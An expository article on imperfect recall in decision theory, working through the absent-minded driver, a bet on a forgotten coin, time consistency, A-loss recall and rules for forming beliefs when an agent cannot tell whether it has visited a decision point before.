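# Imperfect recall in decision theory: expected value and consistency over time when an agent forgets

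## What counts as forgetting in a decision problem, and what does perfect recall guarantee?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard rule is to maximise expected payoff, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. When choices come in sequence, the usual method is to work backwards from the last one, so that the value of each choice depends on the values of those after it. Almost all of this theory assumes that the agent remembers what it has seen and done.

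An agent has imperfect recall when it reaches a decision without information it once held. In the extreme case, it does not even know whether it has already made that decision. The mathematician Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in the early 1950s, and in 1957 John Isbell extended the theory to the extreme case. Game theorists then largely neglected the subject until Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, revived it with a puzzle about a driver who cannot tell two exits apart. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, mention examples beyond human forgetting, such as teams whose members cannot talk to each other, compressed models of games too large to solve, and AI systems that must delete private data or cannot tell a test from real use. Decision theorists must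 work out whether and how expected value and the backward method apply to such agents.

### Trees, information sets and records

A decision tree is a diagram of every order in which the agent's choices and chance events can occur, with a payoff at each end point. At each branching point, either the agent chooses an action or a chance event determines the next branch with fixed probabilities. An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it reaches one of them. The same actions must be available at every point in the set, because otherwise the agent could tell the points apart by their available actions.

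An information set can contain several decision points without the agent having forgotten anything. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *What You Earn from What You Learn*, distinguish information the agent never observed, such as another poker player's cards, from information it observed and later lost. Drawing this distinction exactly requires a record of the agent's past. Piccione and Rubinstein define this record, for each decision point, as the sequence of information sets the agent has passed through and the actions it took at them, ending with its current information set. The agent has perfect recall if all points in the same information set have the same record, and imperfect recall otherwise. Two poker deals that differ only in an opponent's hidden cards leave the player with the same record, so the player has forgotten nothing.

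Other authors word the definition differently, but Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, proved the main versions equivalent, so it doesn't matter which one a paper uses. The assumption that the agent cannot write notes to itself matters more. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out any external device for keeping track of information, which lets them set aside the question of how much the agent should pay for a better memory.

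### Ways to forget

The agent may forget a chance event, as when someone sees how a coin lands, decides whether to enter a bet on it, and later has to call the coin without remembering how it landed. It may forget its own move, as when someone puts a key in one of two drawers and later does not know which one to open. Or it may forget whether it has moved at all, as when someone at a pillbox cannot remember whether they were already there this morning. Piccione and Rubinstein call this last case absentmindedness. Formally, it occurs when a single path through the decision tree visits the same information set more than once.

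The example includes the decision to enter the bet because a record lists only the points at which the agent acts. If the person saw the coin but forgot how it landed before making any decision, the formal model would treat the coin as never observed.

Ritzberger, in *Recall in extensive form games*, similarly divides perfect recall into three independent properties: the agent never forgets what it knew, it never forgets what it did, and its past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, spell out the third and least obvious property. Information set B comes after information set A if some path leads from a point in A to a point in B. This relation must behave like "later than". No set can come after itself, which rules out absentmindedness, and if C comes after B and B comes after A, then C must come after A.

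The order of decisions can also be ambiguous without absentmindedness. Suppose a courier serves two addresses in an order fixed by a coin toss, and at each door cannot tell whether the other delivery is done. Each address comes first under one result of the toss and second under the other, although the courier visits neither twice.

Opinions differ on whether an agent who lacks perfect recall is at fault. Ritzberger argued in the discussion paper *Perfect Recall* that rationality does not imply the ordering property, and so does not imply perfect recall. He thought a case could be made that rationality does imply the rest of perfect recall if the information sets are properly ordered. He and Alós-Ferrer later took the stronger position that a model without perfect recall does not properly capture rational behaviour. Piccione and Rubinstein are more permissive. They use the same tree to model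 a driver who fails to realise that this is the 17th exit because he has lost count and one who cannot work it out from perfectly clear pictures of each intersection.

### Strategies, and two ways of rolling dice

A pure strategy assigns one action to each information set. It cannot assign different actions to two points in the same set, because the agent cannot tell those points apart. A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies, and the agent draws from it once, before the problem starts. A behavioural strategy assigns a probability to each action at each information set, and the agent draws again at every visit.

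By Kuhn's theorem, if an agent has perfect recall, then for every mixed strategy there is a behavioural strategy that reaches each end point with the same probability as the mixed strategy. Perfect recall is also necessary for this. Thompson (1952) proves it in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, and Kuhn proves it in his 1953 paper. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that well-known textbooks show only that perfect recall is sufficient.

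The equivalence fails in the example of the key and the drawers. If the owner tosses a fair coin once, beforehand, to choose either the left drawer both times or the right drawer both times, a burglar cannot predict the drawer and the owner always finds the key. If the owner instead tosses a new coin at each step, the burglar still cannot predict the drawer, but the owner finds the key only half the time. No behavioural strategy both keeps the drawer unpredictable and guarantees that the owner finds the key.

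A behavioural strategy can lack an equivalent mixed strategy only if the decision problem involves absentmindedness, meaning that some path visits the same information set more than once. Hillas and Kvasov, in *Backward Induction in Games without Perfect Recall*, credit Isbell with the formal proof of this result.

### Working backwards with a good memory

Write W(x) for the best expected payoff available from point x onwards. At an end point, W is just the payoff. At a decision point,

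W(x) = max over actions a of Σ P(y | x, a) · W(y),

where y runs over the points that can come next and P(y | x, a) is the probability of landing at y after action a. One fills in the last decisions first and moves towards the start. Battigalli (2026), in *Rational Planning in Multistage Games*, calls this folding back.

This example is adapted from his lecture slides, which use a second player's expected behaviour instead of a coin. The agent can stop and collect 2, or go on and pick one of two bets on a fair coin. The good bet pays 3 on a win, the poor bet pays 1, and both pay nothing on a loss. At the later decision the good bet is worth 3/2 and the poor one 1/2, so W there is 3/2. At the start, stopping gives 2 and going on gives 3/2. The best plan is to stop, and to take the good bet if the agent ever reaches the later decision.

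With hidden information the agent needs one thing more, a probability for each point in its information set I. The probability of reaching a point h is a product. Part of it is c(h), the chance probabilities along the path multiplied together, and the rest is the probability that the agent itself takes the actions on that path. Under perfect recall all points in I share one record, so the agent's own part is the same for each of them and cancels:

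P(h | I) = c(h) / Σ c(h′), with h′ running over all the points in I.

With perfect recall, the probabilities of the agent's own choices cancel, so its beliefs depend only on chance. The agent can therefore compute them before choosing a strategy, and backward induction works over information sets just as it did over single points. When points with different records share an information set, those probabilities may no longer cancel, and backward induction can fail.

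Perfect recall guarantees two things. The first, which concerns whole plans, is that a strategy is optimal exactly when it is time consistent. Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if, at every information set the agent can reach while following it, no other strategy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected value, given beliefs that fit the original strategy. So an agent that starts with an optimal strategy will never find a reason to change it along the way, and any strategy the agent would never have a reason to change is optimal.

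The other guarantee is that the agent can check its plan one action at a time. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces this to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming and gives a proof that is easy to follow in a finite tree. Suppose no change to a single action, at any point, improves the plan from that point on, yet some rival plan does better. From the last point on a path where the two plans differ, the rival departs from the original in only one action. By assumption that departure gains nothing, so the agent can undo it without loss. Undoing earlier departures in the same way eventually leaves a rival with one departure that still beats the original, which contradicts the assumption.

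The one-action check has to cover decisions the plan never reaches. Suppose stopping in the example pays 1 instead of 2, and the plan is "stop, and take the poor bet if the later decision comes up". This plan is worth 1, while going on and taking the good bet would give 3/2. Changing only the first action leads to the poor bet and 1/2, so the one-action check reveals the mistake only at the later decision, where switching bets raises 1/2 to 3/2. A review of whole plans reveals it at the start, because both actions can change together. Time consistency therefore has to be checked only at the information sets the agent reaches.

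### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver sits in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. The first exit on the road leads into a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Both decision points therefore lie in a single information set, and any path that continues past the first exit goes through that set twice.

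The driver has two pure strategies. "Always exit" earns 0 and "always continue" earns 1. Getting home requires continuing once and then exiting, which neither strategy does. Tossing a coin in the bar to choose between them doesn't help either, because the expected payoff is then an average of 0 and 1.

Let him randomise at the intersections instead, continuing with probability p each time by a separate draw. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and ends at the motel with probability p². The expected payoff of the strategy, judged before the trip starts, is its ex ante value U:

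U(p) = 0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, and this is the maximum because the curve bends downwards. The value there is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

| p (probability of continuing) | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | U(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A strategy is planning-optimal if it maximises ex ante value. The driver's planning-optimal strategy is p = 2/3, which beats the best pure strategy by a third of a point even though it sends him into the disastrous area one night in three. It is disputed whether he will still agree with this strategy once he is at an intersection and doesn't know which one it is.

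### Why dice help only the absentminded

A decision problem has no opponent to keep guessing, and an agent who maximises expected payoff normally gains nothing by randomising. Isbell proved that randomising can help only when the agent is absentminded, and Piccione and Rubinstein give the argument in their appendix.

Take a problem without absentmindedness and any behavioural strategy b. Pick one information set X and hold the behaviour everywhere else fixed. No path visits X twice, so the probability of a path contains at most one of the action probabilities at X. The expected payoff therefore has the form

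γ + Σ b(a)·γₐ, summed over the actions a available at X,

where b(a) is the probability of action a and the γ terms do not depend on what the agent does at X. The sum is a weighted average. Putting all the weight on an action with the largest γₐ cannot lower it. Do the same at the next information set, then the next, and the end result is a pure strategy at least as good as b.

For the converse, any tree with absentmindedness has a path that passes through the same information set twice and takes different actions on the two visits. If that path ends in a payoff of 1 and every other path ends in 0, a pure strategy earns 0, because it repeats its action and never reaches the end of that path. A behavioural strategy that gives every action positive probability sometimes reaches it, so its expected payoff is above 0.

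The p² term in the driver's formula allows randomizing to beat every pure strategy. Isbell called problems without absentmindedness linear and the wider class nonlinear. A repeated visit multiplies the same probability by itself, so the expected value can peak at a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which a linear function cannot do. Tewolde and colleagues give a version with three indistinguishable decisions that pays 10 for leaving at the third, 1 for never leaving and 0 for leaving earlier. If p is the probability of continuing, the ex ante value is p³ + 10p²(1 − p), which peaks at about 1.83 when p = 20/27. The best pure strategy again yields 1.

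An absentminded agent can gain by randomizing, but only with some payoffs. If home were worth k to the driver instead of 4, the ex ante value would be kp(1 − p) + p², and its slope at p = 1 would be 2 − k. If k is 2 or less, he does best to drive on every time and end up at the motel.

### The forgetful agent as a team

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger doubt that the driver's problem is well posed. In their formalism, a choice is the set of outcomes it leaves open, and two alternatives at one information set may not overlap. The driver has a single "continue" and a single "exit" for both intersections, and these overlap because continuing at the first intersection leaves "home" open and exiting at the second leads to it. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger also ask, informally, why an agent should regard an outcome as possible if the agent can prevent it. Kuhn's original definition also excluded such trees,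 and Isbell had to drop that restriction to study them.

Isbell's own interpretation offers a partial answer. As Piccione and Rubinstein report it, the decision maker is an organisation of many agents who share the same interests and act on different occasions. The organisation "forgets" because its members cannot communicate or because it has to keep their instructions simple. Thompson had already suggested in 1952 that a player might be a team unable to confer during play. In the driver's problem, a different employee would stand at each intersection, both with the same instructions and neither knowing which intersection is theirs. Each could then reasonably think they might be at the second intersection, because a colleague at the first may already have let the car through. The highest expected payoff the organisation can get from identical instructions is 4/3.

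For problems without absentmindedness, the correspondence between a forgetful player and a team can be made exact. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers games between two opposed sides and assumes that everyone knows how many moves have been made, which excludes absentmindedness. Assigning each of a forgetful player's information sets to a separate teammate produces a team game with the same strategies and payoffs. A mixed strategy corresponds to a team that shares a random draw before play, and a behavioural strategy corresponds to teammates who each randomise independently.

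Their example shows how much a shared coin can help a team. One teammate sees a random bit and publicly announces a bit, then her partner and an opponent each guess the original. The team wins only if the partner is right and the opponent is wrong. If the teammates secretly toss a coin beforehand to decide whether the announcement will be true or inverted, the partner always knows the answer and the opponent learns nothing, so the game is worth 0 to the team. Without the shared coin it is worth −1/2. At the driver's intersections, separate draws do better than a shared one. Employees who all follow one shared toss either all direct the car to exit or all direct it to continue, which is worth at most 1, and the company can reach 4/3 only if they draw separately.

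## Why can a forgetful agent not simply reason backwards from the end?

With perfect recall, an agent's beliefs at its last decision depend only on chance, so it can settle that decision first and work backwards. Without perfect recall, those beliefs may also depend on the agent's own earlier choices. But the earlier choices depend on what the agent will do at the end, so it can't settle either one first.

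The absent-minded driver has this problem too, but the circularity is easier to see without absentmindedness.

### A bet on a forgotten coin

The bet on a forgotten coin is Example 2 in Piccione and Rubinstein. The bettor sees the result of a fair coin toss before deciding whether to enter, but has forgotten it by the time she has to call. The payoffs below come from *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022), with heads and tails in place of the paper's left and right.

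| Coin | Stay out | Enter, then call heads | Enter, then call tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Tails | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Let h be the probability that the bettor enters after heads and t the probability that she enters after tails. When she has to make the call, her probability that the coin landed heads is

μ = h / (h + t).

Calling heads is then worth 3μ − 2(1 − μ) = 5μ − 2, and calling tails is worth −6μ + 4(1 − μ) = 4 − 10μ, so heads is better if μ is above 2/5. Since μ depends on h and t, she needs to know them before she can choose her call. But she should enter after heads only if she will call heads, and after tails only if she will call tails.

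She can try guessing her call, then check whether it is best given the choices it leads to. Suppose she will call tails. Then she should stay out after heads (for 2 rather than −6) and enter after tails (for 4 rather than 2). She reaches the call only when the coin has landed tails, so tails is the right call, as she guessed. This plan has an expected value of ½·2 + ½·4 = 3.

Suppose instead that she expects to call heads. She then enters after heads and stays out after tails, so she reaches the call only after heads, which confirms this guess too. The plan is worth 5/2. She might also expect to toss another fair coin to decide her call. Entering is then worth −3/2 after heads and 1 after tails, both less than the 2 she gets by staying out, so she always stays out and never has to make the call. Working backwards would give a single value if she had a good memory, but here the answer depends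 on the guess she starts with.

The agent can still find the best plan by comparing all eight pure strategies in advance. That plan is to stay out after heads and, after tails, to enter and call tails, for an ex ante value of 3. But once the coin lands heads, the plan gives her 2, and she would rather enter and call heads, which gives 3. The optimal plan is therefore not time consistent. No other plan is either, because the best continuation after heads is to enter and call heads, the best after tails is to enter and call tails, and she must make the same call in both cases.

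Whether she gains by acting on the temptation depends on what she calls next. If she could call heads after heads and still call tails after tails, she would average ½·3 + ½·4 = 7/2, the same as a bettor with perfect memory. But if she enters after heads and then, remembering nothing, calls tails as planned, she gets −6 and her average falls to −1. Halpern and Pass object to the switch because it requires different actions at two points that she supposedly cannot tell apart.

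### Forgetting one's own move

In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 3, chance plays no part and the agent forgets only what it did. A person who hides a key in one of two drawers and has to find it later, after forgetting which one, is in the same position. Suppose finding the key is worth 2 in the right-hand drawer and 1 in the left-hand drawer, and looking in the wrong drawer is worth 0. The best plan is to hide the key in the right-hand drawer and look there.

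The plan "hide left, look left" earns only half as much as the best plan, yet neither action is worth changing on its own. When it is time to look, someone following the plan is sure that the key is on the left, so looking left is correct. When it is time to hide the key, someone who expects to look left gets 1 from hiding it on the left and 0 from hiding it on the right. Choosing the right-hand drawer with probability 1/3 on both occasions also can't be improved by changing one step alone, and its expected value is only 2/3.

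With perfect recall, the person could have found the mistake by checking one action at a time. They would make a separate decision about where to look for each hiding place. If they planned to look left after hiding the key on the right, they could correct that error by itself, and hiding the key on the right would then seem better too. A person who forgets where they hid the key has only one decision about where to look, so they have to change the hiding place and the search together.

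Hillas and Kvasov give a two-player example in which this affects the other player. A forgetful player has to match two of her own moves. Matching them well gives each player 4, matching them badly gives each player 1, and failing to match gives both nothing. Before she moves, the other player can opt out, which gives him 2 and her 6. If he expects her to match badly, he opts out and she gets her best payoff, so her plan to match badly works as a threat. A player with a good memory would never carry out this threat, but the one-action check does not show that it is empty.

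### Passing every review and still falling short

Reviewing whole plans does reveal that "hide left, look left" is inferior, since the person can switch both actions when hiding the key. But an inferior plan can also pass this kind of review. Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 6 has the same structure as the courier's two deliveries, to A and B, in an order set by a coin toss he never sees.

Suppose the courier can quit at each door. Quitting at the first door he comes to is worth 3, quitting at the second is worth 0, and finishing the round is worth 2. His best plan is to quit at whichever door he reaches, which guarantees 3. But suppose he plans to carry on at both. Under that plan, when he stands at A, A is equally likely to be his first door or his second. Carrying on at both doors is worth 2, quitting at A is worth ½·3 + ½·0 = 3/2, and carrying on at A but quitting at B is worth ½·0 +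 ½·2 = 1. He therefore sees no reason to change his plan at A, and the same holds at B. The plan is time consistent, even though it is worth 2 instead of 3.

The courier's beliefs about which door he has reached cause this. If he had planned to quit, any door he reached would be his first, and quitting there would be worth 3. Because he planned to carry on, he thinks he may already be at the second door, where quitting pays nothing. He judges every alternative by these beliefs, so he never makes the comparison that would have been obvious at the depot.

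In that example the best plan is also time consistent, so the agent can find it by picking the better of two stable plans. This isn't possible in a one-person problem that Kline (2005) gives in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*. He tests plans at every information set, including those the agent would reach only by mistake, and only one plan passes. Its expected payoff is 3/2, although another plan has an expected payoff of 2.

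### What the agent can afford to forget

Piccione and Rubinstein's Proposition 2 shows that the optimal strategies and the time-consistent ones are the same if a problem meets two conditions. The problem must have no absentmindedness, and if two points in one information set lie on paths that split at a chance move, the agent must have passed through the same information sets on both paths. Roughly, the agent may forget what it did but not what it learned about chance.

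The problem of the key satisfies the condition because it has no chance moves. The bet on the coin violates it because one path to the call runs through "saw heads" and the other through "saw tails". The courier's round also violates it because he may reach A directly or by way of B. He can't tell the order from either door alone, but he can still lose information about it. Suppose he plans to carry on at A and quit at B. At A he can infer that A came first, since he would have quit at B, but at B he no longer knows which came first.

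The proof shows what the condition does. Without absentmindedness, each path meets an information set X at most once, so the ex ante value of a strategy b is

U(b) = (contribution of the paths that miss X) + Σ P(x | b) · (continuation payoff from x), summed over the points x in X.

Suppose that, at X, some new set of instructions looks better than b. The agent would raise U by following them from X onwards and keeping to b on paths that miss X. The agent can do this unless a later information set lies on both a path through X and a path that misses X, and needs a different action on each. It is enough to consider pure strategies, under which two paths can separate only at a chance move. Under the condition, two paths that separate there cannot meet again in one information set if only one of them went through X. So the agent could have adopted the improvement in advance, which means b was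 not optimal. In the bet on the coin, the two paths do meet again, at the call, so the bettor cannot carry out the improved plan, whose value is 7/2.

The converse holds because, under the condition, the agent's actions don't affect its chance of reaching any of the first information sets it can meet after the opening chance moves. A strategy that is best at each of these sets is therefore best overall. The courier's problem lacks this property because his chance of ever reaching A depends on what he does at B.

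In *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002), Kline identified exactly how much an agent must remember for the two to be equivalent. The condition is called A-loss recall, and Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček define it in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016). For any two points in an information set, either the agent took the same sequence of actions to reach both, or at some earlier information set it took one action on the way to the first point and a different action on the way to the second. Every loss of information can therefore be traced to the agent forgetting one of its own actions.

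Suppose a traveller takes either the coast road or the mountain road, and later forgets both which road he took and everything he saw along it. He has A-loss recall. He still has it if the weather was settled before he left and he never learned what it was. This second case violates Piccione and Rubinstein's condition, because two paths through the decision tree can now split over the weather and then follow different roads, so Kline's condition is strictly more lenient.

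A-loss recall is enough because a definite plan can stand in for the lost memory. Čermák and colleagues prove that, under A-loss recall, an agent who follows a pure strategy can reach only those decision points in an information set that share the same history of its own actions. For example, a traveller who knows that he planned to take the coast road can work out that he took it. They also show that such an agent can carry out every pure plan it could with perfect memory, so in a problem without opponents forgetting does not lower the best expected value it can achieve. The bettor, by contrast, gets 3 points instead of 7/2. All this assumes that the agent remembers its plan.

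Kline's condition is also necessary, in the sense that any tree that violates it has some payoffs for which optimality and time consistency are not equivalent. They may still be equivalent for other payoffs. For example, if staying out of the bet paid 5, the bettor would always stay out and never regret it.

The result for A-loss recall covers only the information sets that the agent reaches while following its plan. Kline gives a one-person problem with A-loss recall in which no plan passes the test once it includes the unreached sets. The forgetful agent may still have an optimal plan that it would never want to leave, but it cannot always add sensible instructions for what to do after a mistake.

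### Can a later self receive new orders?

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, instead leaves the agent's memory alone and argues that time consistency is not a fair test. After heads, the bettor imagines entering and then calling heads. But when she makes the call, she won't know that she has departed from her plan. Her plan has her making the call after tails, so she will assume that the coin landed tails and call tails.

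Battigalli therefore limits what the agent may change when it reviews its plan. It may change its present action and its behaviour at information sets the original plan never reaches. Everywhere else it must expect to follow the plan. He calls a plan constrained time consistent if none of these allowed changes would improve it. The bettor's best plan meets this condition, since entering after heads now means calling tails and getting −6.

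With perfect recall, Battigalli's test agrees with the usual one, because an agent that remembers leaving its plan is then at information sets that the plan never reaches, where it is free to do something new. Battigalli proves that every optimal strategy passes the test, with or without perfect recall. But some strategies that are not optimal also pass, including "enter after heads, stay out after tails, call heads", which has a value of 5/2, and "hide left, look left".

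The test does reject the plan of always staying out. Under that plan the bettor never reaches the call, so after heads she may enter and expect to call heads, and so to get 3 instead of 2. In effect, reaching the call signals to her that she has adopted a new plan, but not which one. This is a weak point, because she could equally have abandoned the old plan after tails, where the gain is larger. Battigalli recognises that such signals are not always convincing, though he finds them more plausible between two moments in one person's life than between two people.

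Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that his restriction suits a team whose members communicate badly, but that people who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to signal whether to fire. Similarly, someone may read a situation report too detailed to memorise and remember only the conclusion about what to do.

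Such cases surely exist, but they don't support the original objection to the bettor's plan. She learns how the coin landed if she receives an order to call heads. If she can send herself that order, she can plan from the start to enter every time and earn 7/2, so the plan worth 3 was never the best one available. Battigalli had already said that if an agent can influence her later beliefs, the model should include that ability, which makes it a different decision problem. An unreliable order would not help her much. If it gets through with probability s, and she otherwise calls tails, entering after heads is worth 3s − 6(1 − s), which exceeds 2 only when s is above 8/9.

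The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves written that their definition presumes an agent who can commit to a future course of action, and that expecting to commit is naive if the agent knows it may revise the plan again. They also wanted a complete model to specify when the agent decides and how far it can use its current knowledge to influence a later choice. The tree for the coin bet doesn't specify either.

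### Revising several decisions together

Hillas and Kvasov try to avoid both kinds of failure. Changing one action at a time is too weak a test, as the key shows. But if the bettor can change her later call because she has seen heads, she is using information she won't have when she makes the call. Their solution lets the agent change its actions at any collection of its information sets together. It must evaluate the change conditional on reaching at least one set in that collection, and may not condition on which set it is currently at.

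This applies to the bettor who has seen heads. She wants to change her choices at two information sets, "saw heads" and the call. Under her original plan, she reaches the first if the coin lands heads and the second if it lands tails. The condition therefore rules out neither result of the toss, so she has to judge the revision over both. Under the revision she would enter every time and call heads, which is worth ½·3 + ½·(−2) = ½. Her original plan is worth 3, so she keeps it.

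Joint revision also resolves the other puzzles. Revising the choices at both drawers together raises the payoff from 1 to 2, and revising those at both doors together raises the courier's payoff from 2 to 3. The table compares the tests.

| Plan | Ex ante value | One action at a time | Constrained time consistent | Time consistent | Hillas and Kvasov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin: enter after tails only, call tails | 3 (best) | passes | passes | fails | passes |
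| Coin: enter after heads only, call heads | 5/2 | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Coin: always stay out, toss for the call | 2 | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Key: right, right | 2 (best) | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Key: left, left | 1 | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Courier: quit at either door | 3 (best) | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Courier: carry on at both | 2 | passes | passes | passes | fails |

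Only the best plans pass the last test. The agent behaves as before until it first reaches a set in the collection, so the revision cannot change the probability of getting there or the payoff on paths that avoid the collection. Any gain conditional on reaching the collection therefore raises the plan's ex ante value, which is impossible if the plan is already optimal. An inferior plan fails because the collection may include all of the agent's information sets, so the revision can replace the whole plan with a better one.

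Hillas and Kvasov also define beliefs over the strategies in use, including those of chance, rather than just assigning a probability to each point in an information set. Those probabilities are not enough because a forgetful player's beliefs can depend on which of its own pure strategies it is following. They show this with a slightly modified game from Kuhn's 1953 paper, in which the optimal play is a lottery over two pure strategies. At the same information set, the player gives the left-hand point a probability of 3/7 under one strategy and 1 under the other. With perfect recall, their definitions give the same equilibria as the standard ones.

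Checking every collection of information sets restores the standard of backward induction, but it is less convenient. An agent with n information sets has 2ⁿ − 1 collections to consider, and the largest is the original planning problem. Čermák and colleagues note that finding a best plan is computationally hard in general under imperfect recall, whereas A-loss recall allows an efficient method.

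## What should an agent believe when it cannot tell whether it has been here before?

The courier who plans to carry on at both doors uses Bayes' rule to work out that door A is equally likely to be his first or his second. The rule divides the probability that a possibility and the evidence are both true by the probability of the evidence. His two probabilities add up to one because he cannot reach A both first and second on the same round.

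The absent-minded driver can reach both of his intersections on the same trip. He is certain to reach the first and reaches the second with probability p. Since he is also certain to reach the information set, Bayes' rule divides both probabilities by 1, so they remain 1 and p and add up to 1 + p. The sum can exceed 1 because "I reach the first intersection tonight" and "I reach the second intersection tonight" can both be true. But the driver wants to know which intersection he is at now, and the decision tree gives no probability for that.

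Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, distinguish the probability of reaching an information set at least once from the expected number of visits to it, which can exceed 1. For the driver, the probability is 1 and the expected number of visits is 1 + p. The two quantities differ only when the agent is absentminded, and each is the basis of a rule for forming beliefs.

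### Counting visits or counting trips

Piccione and Rubinstein define both rules. Write P(h | b) for the probability that an agent following strategy b reaches point h. Frequency beliefs divide this by the expected number of visits to the information set I:

μ(h | I) = P(h | b) / Σ P(h′ | b), with h′ running over all the points in I.

The driver's probability of being at the first intersection is then 1/(1 + p). If he makes the trip a hundred times and continues with probability p = 1/2, he reaches the first intersection a hundred times and the second about fifty times, so about two thirds of his arrivals are at the first. The formula is Bayes' rule when there is no absentmindedness, but Piccione and Rubinstein warn that with absentmindedness it resembles Bayes' rule only in notation.

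Z-consistent beliefs start from complete runs. Let P(z | b) be the ex ante probability of run z, and K(z) the number of times that run visits I. Then

μ(h | I) = [Σ P(z | b)/K(z), over the runs through h] / [Σ P(z | b), over the runs that visit I].

The driver leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, and that trip has only one intersection. With probability p his trip has two intersections, and each gets probability p/2. His probability of being at the first intersection is therefore (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

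| p (probability of continuing) | First intersection, frequency beliefs | First intersection, Z-consistent beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The rules agree at both ends of the table, where every trip has one intersection (p = 0) or every trip has two (p = 1). In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern (2018) proves that they agree exactly when all the runs that could have brought the agent to the information set visit it equally often. In between, frequency beliefs give the second intersection more weight, because a trip that reaches both intersections counts twice.

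These rules are also called generalised thirding and generalised double halving, names that come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Frequency beliefs give 1/3, because a third of all wakings follow heads. Z-consistent beliefs give 1/2, because the coin lands heads in half of all experiments. Halpern points out that "half the trials" and "half the time" normally mean the same thing but differ in this problem.

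He also gives a variant in which thirding looks much less natural. The coin has a 0.99 probability of landing heads, but if it lands tails, the researchers wake her 9,900 times. She goes to sleep almost certain that it will land heads. If she counts wakings, she wakes up almost certain that it landed tails, although she always knew that she would wake.

Z-consistent beliefs require the extra assumption that visits on the same run are equally likely. The story does not determine how likely Monday is compared with Tuesday when the coin has landed tails. In earlier work with Mark Tuttle, Halpern assigned a probability to the two days together but not to each day separately. Piccione and Rubinstein worked with frequency beliefs but called the alternative reasonable too, and had no firm view on which was right.

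### A plan that is worth more on arrival

Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, noticed a discrepancy that arises even if the driver never thinks of changing his plan. Take the planning-optimal p = 2/3, worth 4/3 at the bar. At the first intersection the whole trip still lies ahead, so the continuation payoff is also 4/3. At the second it is 4·⅓ + 1·⅔ = 2. Under frequency beliefs the driver gives these cases probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5, so he expects

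⅗·(4/3) + ⅖·2 = 8/5.

The driver was certain to reach an intersection, yet the same plan seems to be worth more once he gets there. Piccione and Rubinstein report the argument that he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip when he is at the bar, but would refuse it at an exit.

Counting nine typical trips shows where the extra value comes from. On three he takes the first exit and gets 0, on two he gets home for 4, and on four he ends at the motel for 1. The total is 12, or 4/3 per trip. On these trips he passes 15 intersections. If he writes down the trip's final payoff at each one, he records the payoffs for home and the motel twice per trip, so the notes total 24 and average 24/15 = 8/5. This is a correct average over intersections, but he averages only 4/3 per trip. In general, the average over intersections is 2U(p)/(1 + p), because every trip with a nonzero payoff passes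 two intersections.

Grove and Halpern argue that under absentmindedness, the expected value of a problem, judged from the middle of it, is not well defined without further assumptions. They make these assumptions explicit by assigning probabilities to pairs, each made up of a complete run and one visit on that run. They compare two ways of doing this. The first divides each run's ex ante probability among its visits. The second gives every visit the full probability of its run, then scales the results down to add up to one. For p = 2/3, the pairs are as follows.

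| Run and visit | Payoff | Run's probability shared among its visits | Full probability for each visit, then scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes first exit, at first intersection | 0 | 1/3 | 3/15 |
| Gets home, at first intersection | 4 | 1/9 | 2/15 |
| Gets home, at second intersection | 4 | 1/9 | 2/15 |
| Motel, at first intersection | 1 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel, at second intersection | 1 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
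| Total probability of first intersection | | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| Expected payoff | | 4/3 | 8/5 |

Sharing gives the Z-consistent beliefs, while full counting gives the frequency beliefs. Under sharing, the gap disappears for any p because each run's shares add up to its ex ante probability. If the agent might not reach the information set, its expected payoff there under sharing equals the plan's ex ante value conditional on reaching it.

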